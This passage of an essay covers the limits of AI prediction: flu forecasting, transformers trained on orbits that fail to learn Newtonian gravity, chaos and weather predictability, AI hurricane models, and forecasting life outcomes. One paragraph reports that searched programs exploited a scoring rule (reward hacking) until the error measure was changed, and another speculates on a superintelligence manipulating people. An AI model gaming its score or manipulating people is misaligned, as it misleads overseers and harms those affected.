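A more capable system could examine far more candidates than Google did in 2008, but it would also find more matches by chance. If it tested one combined series for each of the roughly 1.25 × 10¹⁵ pairs among 50 million queries, the best unrelated one would have a correlation of about 0.6 over 128 independent weeks, up from 0.46 for single queries. Testing more candidates therefore requires more independent data or better reasons to prefer some over others. A more intelligent system can find better reasons, but new data arrive slowly because the United States has only one winter flu season a year.

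Knowledge from other sources can partly make up for having few flu seasons to learn from. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lessler, 2026) describes an AI model that forecast flu best when 30 per cent of its training examples were real epidemics and 70 per cent were simulated. The simulations added what epidemiologists know about how flu spreads, which a few dozen winters of data might not reveal. *Chronos-2* (2026) tested a general forecasting model with no special training for the task. The model beat a European ensemble of specialist forecasts at longer horizons, especially for acute respiratory infections.

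A powerful selector also needs a score that rewards the right thing. Martinson and colleagues found that their search could produce programs that exploited the scoring rule, known as reward hacking, and that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented this. They also used an automated judge to check that programs meant to follow a scientific theory did follow it. A superintelligence might design better scores and checks, but it would still need a count of actual hospital admissions to score a forecast of them.

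## An AI that predicts planetary orbits without the law of gravity

In the early 17th century, the German astronomer Johannes Kepler found three rules that fit the planets' motions extremely well. Each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so the third rule predicts a year of √(5.2³), or about 11.9, Earth years, which matches observation. Kepler wanted causes as well as calculations, and Shalyt and colleagues point out that he called his work "celestial physics". But nobody could use his rules to explain falling apples or the tides.

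Isaac Newton later derived all three rules from his laws of motion and a single law of gravity,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple is, so its acceleration should be 3,600 times smaller, or 0.0027 metres per second squared. This matches its orbit. The law also explains the tides, because the Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side. In 1846 it led astronomers to Neptune, whose pull was disturbing Uranus.

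Someone who knew only Kepler's laws could say where Jupiter will be next year, but not how long our year would be if the Sun were twice as heavy and Earth stayed at the same distance (258 days). Questions like the second can test whether a good predictor also has knowledge that applies beyond the cases it came from.

### Ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits would also learn Newtonian mechanics. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and the star at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next bin in the sequence.

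The network became very accurate, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stayed where it was. For predictions a hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

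### The inductive bias probe

To find out what these predictions were based on, Vafa and colleagues trained the network on a few examples of a new quantity and examined how it predicted the rest. A few examples always fit many rules. The sequence 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if each number is double the last, but with 7 if the amount added grows by one each time. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some rules over others. If a network has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should favour rules that depend on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which together make up the system's state.

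The inductive bias probe tests this in four steps:

1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a random weighted sum of its components, and calculate it for 100 examples.
2. Train a copy of the network further on these examples, which is called fine-tuning.
3. Use the copy to predict the quantity for orbits outside the examples.
4. Repeat this with 100 invented quantities, and measure how similar the predictions for each pair of orbits are.

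For two orbits x and x′, the similarity is

I(x, x′) = −E[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²],

where m_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset D and E is the average over all the datasets. Orbits in similar states should get similar predictions whatever the quantity, and orbits in different states should usually get different ones. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues calculated the same measure for an "oracle", a simple model that received the true states as its input.

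The network did poorly. It made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. They gave it the correct force at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits of our own solar system's planets, and its predictions for the other points were poor. On a larger set of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe the network's predictions. Five random samples produced five different formulas, including

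F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

Three of the five did not contain the distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

The formulas show that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but they are weak evidence that the network had learned five other laws. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and if no short one fits well, it may return a different odd one for each sample.

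The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the oracle received the masses directly. A planet's orbit contains almost no information about its mass, since heavy and light bodies fall alike. The star's wobble could reveal the mass, but Jupiter moves the Sun by only about a third of the width of one bin. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the planet's mass made no difference. In the test with formulas, they supplied two correct forces for every system, and one is enough to fix the unknown constant. The network failed both tests.

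The researchers also tested three large language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the star at the origin, and the size of the force at ten of them. The prompt called the force values "outcomes" without mentioning force. Most of the predictions for the other positions were poor. The missing values could all have been calculated from one known value, because the force is inversely proportional to the square of the distance from the star. The training text of all three models would have contained this law many times, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may well do better.

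### Othello boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in networks trained on the board game Othello, and could partly explain it in that case. After training on 20 million games, a transformer's top choice for the next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. The state in Othello is the position of all the pieces, and different orders of moves can lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the network scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. An identical network with no training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves made the network worse at telling boards apart.

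Many different boards allow exactly the same legal moves, and the trained network was more likely to confuse such boards with each other. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced one with pieces in the wrong places but the correct set of legal moves, so they had kept roughly the information needed to predict the next move.

Other researchers have found more complete models of the world inside networks. Neel Nanda and colleagues could read the Othello board from a network's internal activity, and Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found a rough map of the world inside a language model. These findings are compatible with the probe's results, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use on a new task. Training on games did help the transformer, raising its accuracy at identifying which player had more pieces from 75 to 96 per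 cent.

### From a hundred past positions to two

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to the 7,000 bins. The network starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Even after training, its internal map of space was so rough that a circular orbit became four blurred clumps. A network cannot apply an inverse-square law without working out distances accurately.

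Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates and added noise during training so the network would learn to correct small errors. These changes improved its predictions, but it still did not represent force accurately. It fitted ellipses, as Kepler had, when given 100 past positions. Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activity with an R² of 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force.

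They then let the network use only the latest two positions. For a short time step τ, Newtonian mechanics gives the next position as

r(t + τ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − τ) + a(t)τ²,

which is a rearrangement of the formula for the falling apple's acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. The R² for force rose to 0.999, while the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

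A general-purpose network that received only positions came to represent the force of gravity, so the original failure was not inherent in learning from data. Liu and colleagues did help the network by choosing the limit of two positions, knowing that Newtonian mechanics has this form. Their task was also easier because every star had the same mass. They looked for force inside the network, which is different from testing whether it can use force in a new task.

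The network that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than the one that represented force, because it used a long history, which reduces the effect of noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore have favoured Kepler's approach. The data gave no reason to prefer Newton's, because the planets in the original simulations did not pull on one another. Every orbit was an exact ellipse, and Kepler's rules, with a suitable constant for each star, predicted the same positions as Newton's law. The predictions would have differed for planets that disturb each other, as Neptune disturbs Uranus. A superintelligence could look for such cases, or prefer one short law that covers many tasks to a separate rule for each.

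Greater scale may not be enough without such changes. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five network designs on eight kinds of physical system. Larger models and more complex training data helped in some conditions, but not reliably in conditions unlike those in training. Models that answer questions about videos can also rely on shortcuts. In *NewtPhys* (2026), 12 of 31 such models did better when the researchers hid the object the question was about.

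### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss a broader possible limit, which they call the abstraction barrier. Present AI systems learn mainly from text and other material in which people have already divided the world into concepts. The hypothesis is that such systems can recombine these concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones, and so might surpass people only in speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, and write that current models lack a mechanism to discover concepts such as "force" from scratch.

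Liu and colleagues' network is a counterexample to the strongest version of this claim, because it had no text from which to inherit the concept of force. People chose its design, though, and recognised the quantity inside it as force. The thought experiment also sets a standard that no human has met. Physicists needed more than two centuries and a great many experiments to get from Newton to Einstein.

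The hypothesis rests on an argument by Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors, that computation needs an experiencing agent to connect its symbols with physical reality. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends Lerchner's argument, says its main target is the idea that AI systems could be conscious. Even if they cannot be conscious, it doesn't follow that they cannot find useful new concepts. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) points out that the basic parts of a computing system need not be concepts. For example, Rule 110, a cellular automaton with only black and white cells, can in principle carry out any computation.

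Researchers have begun to run versions of the thought experiment. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (roughly, "Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"), describes a model that Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. When Hla described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, one of the model's answers included the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's light quanta, but the model usually failed. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a larger model trained on text from before 1931. When Sloan asked whether electric circuits might correspond to George Boole's logic, a connection Shannon made in 1937, its answer was "I think not." Yet given a few examples, it could write some correct programs in Python, a language invented some sixty years after the model's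 training text ends.

Neither result settles much, because both models are far weaker than the best current ones. Sloan notes that talkie has no training in long chains of reasoning. Later knowledge can also leak into the training text, and Zhang reports that talkie sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

Mathematics provides better evidence that AI can produce general results. In May 2026 an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Zhang, Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-authored the orbit study, considers this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced small new abstractions instead of relying on brute-force search. He adds that it also drew on ideas already in the literature. Genewein and colleagues mention a computer-checked AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a general statement about the limits of quantum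 speed-ups that no collection of examples could establish.

In physics, Shalyt and colleagues credit AI with new formulas, including one for the concentration of dark matter, but put a question mark in place of an AI-made mathematical framework. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models are structurally incapable of leaping from experience to new axioms. So far, the evidence shows only that they have not made a leap as large as Einstein's.

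Even a system that formed new concepts easily would face one part of the abstraction barrier. Genewein and colleagues point out that it would have to test those concepts against the physical world, and some experiments, such as those on a drug's long-term effects, cannot be hurried.

### Knowing gravity without Newton's formula

A system could know about gravity without containing anything that looks like Newton's formula. Its answers would have to remain correct when conditions change, for example when the star is heavier, another planet passes close by, or the falling object is an apple. The orbit network could handle new solar systems of a familiar kind, so it had some knowledge of orbits, but little of gravity. There are far too many possible questions about gravity for any system to store every answer separately, so a system that could answer them all would need something equivalent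 to Newton's law, in whatever form.

Shalyt and colleagues consider that some AI discoveries may depend on mathematics that people cannot follow. They still want explicit theories, because a theory with stated principles can be proved wrong, while a predictor without them can only be retrained. It is also possible to predict accurately while holding false beliefs. Ptolemy described the bending of light quite well while believing that we see by rays leaving the eye. These are good reasons for people to ask a machine for laws, but they don't show that the machine needs laws in human form to know something.

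Checking such a machine would be difficult. The inductive bias probe can test only for a world model that somebody has already described, and Liu and colleagues had to know they were looking for force, so neither method could identify a correct law that no human had thought of. Researchers would have to test the machine's predictions in new situations, as astronomers tested Newton's law by pointing a telescope where it predicted Neptune would be.

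## How far ahead the weather can be forecast

Astronomers can predict where Neptune will be in a century, but nobody can predict whether it will rain in London in three weeks. Laplace attributed such differences to ignorance, but small errors also grow much faster in weather forecasts. They double in a few days or less, while errors in the orbits of the inner planets take millions of years to double.

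A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially until the outcomes are no more alike than two states picked at random. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this by accident around 1960, when he restarted a computer simulation from figures rounded to three decimal places and got completely different weather.

If errors double every t days, the prediction horizon is

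T = t × log₂(E / e),

where e is the error at the start and E is the largest error that leaves the forecast useful. Suppose errors double every 1.5 days and begin at 1/64 of the tolerable size. They reach that size after six doublings, or nine days. Instruments a thousand times better would allow about ten more doublings and extend the forecast by 15 days. To gain another 15 days, the instruments would have to improve a thousandfold again. Even if the starting error were one part in 10¹⁶, which is the width of an atom compared with the width of a large storm, the horizon would be only about 80 days.

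The same formula would limit a superintelligence with perfect equations. Unlike the limits on Laplace's demon, which hold even without chaos, this one affects questions that have nothing to do with the predictor. Under the formula, precise enough measurements would make it possible to forecast any length of time ahead, but Lorenz came to think that the real atmosphere can't be forecast beyond a certain point, however precise the measurements.

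### Halving the grid boxes

In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) proposed that two almost identical states of some fluids become as different as two random states within a finite time, and that making the initial difference smaller cannot lengthen this time. This is because the atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, and errors in the smaller ones grow faster. In his talk *Predictability*, Lorenz (1972) estimated that errors in large weather patterns double in about three days, while errors in the positions of individual clouds double in hours or less. After a day or so, the errors in the clouds cause errors in the large patterns. Halving the errors in the fine detail would therefore extend a forecast by only a few hours.

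Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives a simple version of the calculation. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 kilometres wide in the best global models, and treat the air inside each box as uniform. Imagine that we could observe the atmosphere perfectly, and that a model with these boxes gave good forecasts for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes would remove some error, but the remaining error would be in smaller motions. If errors in these motions double twice as fast, the improvement adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and infinitely many halvings give

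7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

After 23 halvings the boxes would be about a millimetre wide, and all further halvings together would extend the forecast by less than a tenth of a second.

The result depends on how quickly the gains shrink. In ordinary three-dimensional turbulence, each gain is about 0.63 times the one before, which would make the total 19 days. If small motions lost their predictability no faster than large ones, every halving would add seven days and there would be no limit. The main objection to Lorenz's model, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that it combines equations for two-dimensional flow with the 5/3 spectrum, a distribution of energy in which small motions are energetic enough to make the gains shrink. Aircraft measurements show roughly this distribution in the atmosphere, but only at scales below a few hundred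 kilometres.

Palmer explains how deterministic equations could have a finite horizon. The horizon would be finite for any starting error, however small, and infinite only if the error were exactly zero. When he wrote, nobody had proved that the standard equations of fluid flow behave this way. In practice the starting error is never zero, if only because heat keeps air molecules in random motion.

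*Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* traces the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who based it on an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz's own calculation gave limits of about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

Present forecasts may fail for reasons other than Lorenz's limit. Lorenz said in 1972 that most errors came from incomplete observations of the large patterns and from imperfect models. Durran and Gingrich (2014) likewise concluded from simulations of two winter storms that large-scale errors may often limit regional forecasts. More data and better models could reduce these errors, so a superintelligence could probably improve on present forecasts before it reached Lorenz's limit.

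### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do. They point out that a task can leave little room to improve on human performance either because it is easy, like noughts and crosses, or because nobody could do it well. They place long-range prediction of chaotic systems in the second group. Instruments have finite precision, calculations involve rounding, and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out exact knowledge of every particle. Chaos amplifies the resulting errors. As the horizon formula shows, the forecast horizon grows only logarithmically with the precision of measurement, and intelligence is less useful to a system that cannot foresee the results of its plans.

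Heninger and Johnson suggest that the same may be true of people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions but not in others. It is not settled whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty into different thoughts and actions, but they think chaos probably does make some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to control a person precisely over a long period. Copying a brain in software might also be much harder, because a simplified model of a chaotic neuron would not reproduce what the real one did. The copy might need to include proteins or even atoms.

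The argument is much stronger for weather than for brains. Chaos in the parts of a system doesn't always make the whole unpredictable. The molecules in a car tyre move chaotically, for example, but the pressure is steady. Much human behaviour is also easy to predict. Almost anyone offered a choice between £5 and £50 will take the £50, even if their neurons behave chaotically. Manipulation doesn't require certainty, since fraudsters make a living although most of the people they approach ignore them.

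A copied brain would not have to think exactly what the original would have thought at a given moment. If chaos in neurons only adds unpredictable variation, a random number generator could do the same, and the copy could still behave like the same person. Heninger and Johnson's argument would be stronger if some human ability depended on the exact microscopic details. They consider it plausible that some abilities depend on amplified atomic uncertainty, but leave the question open.

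### Averages, precautions and small pushes

Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its exact behaviour is not. Lorenz thought that butterflies could change when tornadoes occur but not how often, and that average temperature or total rainfall over a week might be predictable further ahead than the weather on a given day. Climate projections rely on statistics being predictable in this way. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, explain that the aim is to estimate how the statistics will change with, for example, more greenhouse gases, rather than to forecast the weather on a particular day decades ahead.

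In some chaotic systems even the statistics drift unpredictably, and in others they depend on the starting state. Beucler and colleagues also think it infeasible to learn from past observations alone how the climate will respond to unprecedented conditions. A system would need physical knowledge as well.

People can often make good decisions without knowing what will happen. Forecasters typically run about 50 simulations from slightly different starting states. If 20 per cent of the simulations produce a flood, they can put the chance of a flood at roughly 20 per cent. Palmer describes how relief agencies once waited for a disaster before sending food and medicine, but now act when the forecast probability passes a threshold. If moving supplies early costs £1 million and would prevent £10 million of losses in a flood, it is worth doing whenever the probability is above 10 per cent. A superintelligence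 could plan in the same way, and could also prefer plans that work in any weather.

A superintelligence could also act to make the future more predictable. A good pinball player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it, rather than calculating its path through the bumpers. Chaos can even help, because small pushes have large effects. If the effect of a push doubles every 1.5 days, a push made 15 days in advance needs to be only about a thousandth of the size of the intended change. In the early 1980s, NASA used small engine burns and several passes by the Moon to send an old satellite to a comet.

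That worked because the engineers could predict where each burn would lead. To choose the right push, a system must know the present state with an error smaller than the effect of the push. Otherwise it will change the future without knowing how. Lorenz noted that if a butterfly could cause a tornado, it could equally well prevent one.

Frequent corrections make steering much easier. A cyclist stays upright by reacting to each wobble, without foreseeing the whole ride. This requires continuous observation and control, and it may fail if somebody else is pushing the other way. Chaos therefore limits what a superintelligence can control less than what it can predict. For example, a farmer who installs irrigation makes the harvest more predictable without getting any better at forecasting next month's rain.

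### A month of good forecasts, found afterwards

In the past few years, neural networks have become some of the best tools for forecasting the weather. They learn from about 40 years of global weather records to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours or a day ahead. To forecast further, they take their own output as the next input. According to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026), a trained network can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a modern physics-based model. The networks still depend on physics-based models, which help turn scattered observations into the complete global records used for training and for starting each forecast.

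In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) used one of these networks, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit. They ran a forecast from the standard estimate of the atmosphere's state at a given time, compared the result with the weather that followed, and calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. Then they made those changes and ran the forecast again. They repeated this many times, first matching two days of weather and then gradually longer periods.

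They did this for 732 starting times, midnight and noon on every day of 2020. The error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of these times they extended the search to 32 days. The extended forecasts were about as accurate on day 15 as ordinary ones were on day 5. The extended forecasts stayed useful by a common standard until day 27.5 and had some detectable skill until day 33. Earlier studies with physics-based models had mostly put the limit at 15 to 17 days outside the tropics.

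Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the search for the starting states used the weather that the forecasts were supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim say they have no method for finding such states in real time. Similarly, someone who has seen 20 coin flips could try about a million seeds in a random number generator until one reproduced all 20, but that seed would not help predict the next flip.

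GraphCast's success means more than this, because a starting state contains only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the 32 days of weather that GraphCast had to reproduce from it. No search could have found a starting state that matched so much weather unless GraphCast's simulated atmosphere changed in much the same way as the real one. The average correction also made physical sense, because it strengthened tropical air circulation, which other evidence suggests the standard records underestimate.

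Vonich and Hakim then put the 732 improved starting states into Pangu-Weather, a network from Huawei. Its error at four days fell by 21 per cent on average, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. Many of the changes to the starting states therefore probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults. The test was somewhat unfair to the method, since Pangu-Weather could use only part of each improved state.

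Vonich and Hakim think their results suggest that errors in small motions affect large weather patterns only weakly. They argue that if those errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state could give good forecasts for a month. But even on Lorenz's account, a perfect model that started from the exact state of the atmosphere would be right indefinitely. His limit applies to a forecaster who cannot distinguish the true state from others very close to it, so a good starting state can exist even if no one could find it in advance. Vonich and Hakim have shown that a model without small-scale detail can follow the large-scale weather of 2020 for a month, which is surprising, but they have not shown that anyone could have predicted that weather.

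### Networks that predict yesterday

GraphCast and similar networks lack the rapid growth of small errors on which Lorenz's limit depends. Researchers test for this growth by running a model from several almost identical starting states, then repeating the test with smaller and smaller differences. In physics-based models, the smallest differences grow fastest, often by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so shrinking them further adds little forecast time. In AI models, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) that differences of every size grow at about the same moderate rate. The networks are chaotic, but only in the simple way that the horizon formula describes. Chen and colleagues examined four newer models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. Errors in these models did spread from small scales to large ones,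 but the models reproduced the rapid early growth poorly.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a network to estimate yesterday's weather from today's. Its estimates remained skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a matching network that worked forwards.

This is strange because friction and mixing erase the traces of earlier states. Once someone has stirred milk into coffee, the cup looks the same wherever the milk went in. Running the equations of such a process backwards amplifies small differences instead of smoothing them out, so tiny errors grow very quickly. A physics-based weather model run in reverse would soon produce nonsense.

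Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both oddities, and much of the networks' accuracy, to coarse-graining, which means leaving out small or fast features of a system. The training data typically describe the weather every 6 to 24 hours and contain little trace of individual clouds or gusts. A network trained on these data learns how clouds affect large weather systems on average. It doesn't simulate each cloud, so it has no errors in individual clouds to amplify.

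They tested this on Lorenz 96, a set of equations that behaves like a much simplified atmosphere. Eight slow variables represent large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones represent small-scale motion. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained twelve networks of the same design on data with different amounts of detail, some to forecast and some to work backwards. The two extremes were very different:

| Training data | Forecasts of the slow variables | Predictions of the past | Growth of tiny differences |
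|---|---|---|---|
| Slow variables only, at long intervals | Accurate | Skilful | Moderate, at the same rate for every size |
| All variables, at every time step | Errors about seven times larger | Quickly blew up | Rapid, as in the equations themselves |

The networks that saw everything behaved more like the real system but predicted its large-scale behaviour worse.

Pangu-Weather allows a test with real weather because Huawei trained four networks for it, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one on its own. The 24-hour network gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the 1-hour network for only 2.0 days. Small differences also grew much faster in the 1-hour network, somewhat as they do in physics-based models.

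The drop may also be due to the number of steps, because the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many to cover the same period and each can add a new error. The network also produced small-scale motion that its training data barely contained, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that it had learned the true butterfly effect. In the Lorenz 96 test, however, networks that were given only the slow variables mostly kept the behaviour in the first row of the table even when they took the shortest steps. This suggests that the number of steps doesn't fully explain the drop.

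Leaving detail out made these networks better at prediction. By the data-processing inequality, detailed data must still contain at least as much information about next week's weather as any coarse summary of them, and an ideal reasoner could ignore whatever didn't help. But a bounded observer with an imperfect model may do better if it doesn't try to track individual clouds. An insurer can similarly estimate how many accidents its customers will have next year without modelling individual journeys.

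The same finding helps explain why an old objection to forecasting from past data failed. Lorenz and others had considered searching the records for a day that closely resembled today and seeing what happened next. By one estimate, this would require about 10³⁰ years of records. Neural networks need only about 40 years, partly because they learn general rules for how weather changes instead of looking for a matching day, and partly because they can ignore so much detail.

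Coarse-graining has drawbacks too. Beucler and colleagues report that AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking events unlike anything in their training data. Networks trained to minimise squared error also tend to blur their forecasts. If a storm might pass either north or south of a city, the forecast with the smallest expected error is a weaker storm spread across both routes, which will not happen.

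### The 2026 hurricane season

Coarse weather models generally predict a hurricane's path better than its strength. The path depends mostly on winds over a very large area, while the strength depends heavily on a core that may be only tens of kilometres across.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, deals with this partly by learning from a database of past cyclones as well as from global weather records. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), who include staff of the US National Hurricane Center, describe it in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*. Their abstract, which appears in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*, reports that the model's forecasts of the path, strength and size of storms from 2023 to 2025 gave, on average, at least a day more warning than those of leading operational models. The improvement was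 about as large as all the progress of the previous decade.

The model has also done well in live use. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, up to 6 September, the model's predictions of storms' paths in 2026 beat the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by as much as 30 per cent at five days. In October, Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin in Florida. Meszaros (2026) writes in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models at first predicted the storm would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the right part of Florida from the start.

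Its forecasts of strength were only about as good as the official ones, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did better. The AI model of the European weather centre, ECMWF, did far worse in 2025, when its forecasts of strength were less accurate than a guess from long-run averages. A simple correction has since cut those errors by about two-thirds in tests on the same season, so the coarse forecasts contained useful information about a storm's strength even though the model had not represented that strength directly. But according to ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, it is still difficult to predict exactly when a storm will strengthen most.

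An extra day of warning matters a great deal to people in a hurricane's path, but it doesn't test Lorenz's argument, because forecasts three to five days ahead are well within two weeks. Those people also need forecasts that are steady as well as accurate. Lowry notes that DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, were more accurate on average than the official ones but jumped around much more. The National Hurricane Center changes its forecasts gradually, even at some loss of accuracy, because a steady forecast is easier to use when deciding whether to evacuate a coast.

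## Predicting who will have a child

Researchers trying to predict what will happen to a particular person have no well-tested equations like those weather forecasters use for how the air moves, and much of what matters in the person's life goes unrecorded. Two large competitions have tested how accurate such predictions can be when the records are unusually detailed.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

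The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of American children born in large cities around 2000. In 2017 its researchers held back some of their newest data and invited others to predict them. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the results. The organisers supplied 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. The 160 teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit", the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had taken part in job training. The teams could train their models on these outcomes for half of the families.

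The organisers measured accuracy on other families by

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the actual outcome, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even at 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than the error from guessing the average.

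A benchmark model used four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome, or a similar measure, at age nine. It did only slightly worse than the best models and better than many of the others. The teams used a wide range of methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than the best predictions were to the actual outcomes.

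To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. The best model had predicted that a boy they call Charles would have a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but he reported 1.75. Charles attended an online school, and that term he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother eventually stopped this, and his grades recovered. Lola did better than the model predicted, with 3.75 instead of 3.04. An elderly neighbour had looked after her before school, and her grandparents had provided an address that let her attend a better school, but the data did not include this help. Hennessey had an average of 1.25, while the model predicted 2.71. At age nine she had described herself as "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer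 available, and it could not show how bad things were. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police.

These explanations are plausible, but hindsight makes it easy to find one. Other children probably played games in basements and still got good grades.

Lundberg and colleagues divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²].

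Here X is everything the data contain about a person, Y is the outcome and f is the model. The first part comes from differences in outcome between people whose data are identical. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error, because no model that uses the same variables can remove it. The second part, learning error, comes from the gap between the model's prediction and the average outcome for people with the same data.

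Data on more families would reduce the learning error. Asking each family more questions would reduce the irreducible error, but could increase the learning error by adding relationships to estimate. With 1,000 variables, a model that considers each variable and each pair of variables has 500,500 numbers to estimate, and the teams had only 2,121 families to learn from. A superintelligence might know enough about childhood to rule out most of these relationships in advance. But it still could not distinguish Lola from a girl with identical data but no helpful grandparents.

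### Dutch births from 2021 to 2023

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with far more data. Entrants used information from 2020 or earlier to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Births suit such a test because they are recorded accurately and medical research gives some idea of how much they depend on chance.

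The 147 researchers who made valid entries began with a survey. It had more than 30,000 variables, including health, personality and whether people wanted children, but outcomes were known for only 1,382 people. Some teams then worked with government registers covering almost six million people, nearly everyone in this age group. The registers included income, jobs, education, housing and partners, in some cases since the mid-1990s, and linked people to relatives, neighbours, colleagues and classmates. The teams had no access to medical records, and the registers contained nothing about people's plans.

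In the register data, 15 per cent of people had a child. A model that always predicted "no" would therefore be right 85 per cent of the time, and the best model was right only 87 per cent of the time. For every 1,000 people, its results were roughly as follows:

| | Had a child | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a child | 96 | 79 |
| Model predicted no child | 54 | 771 |

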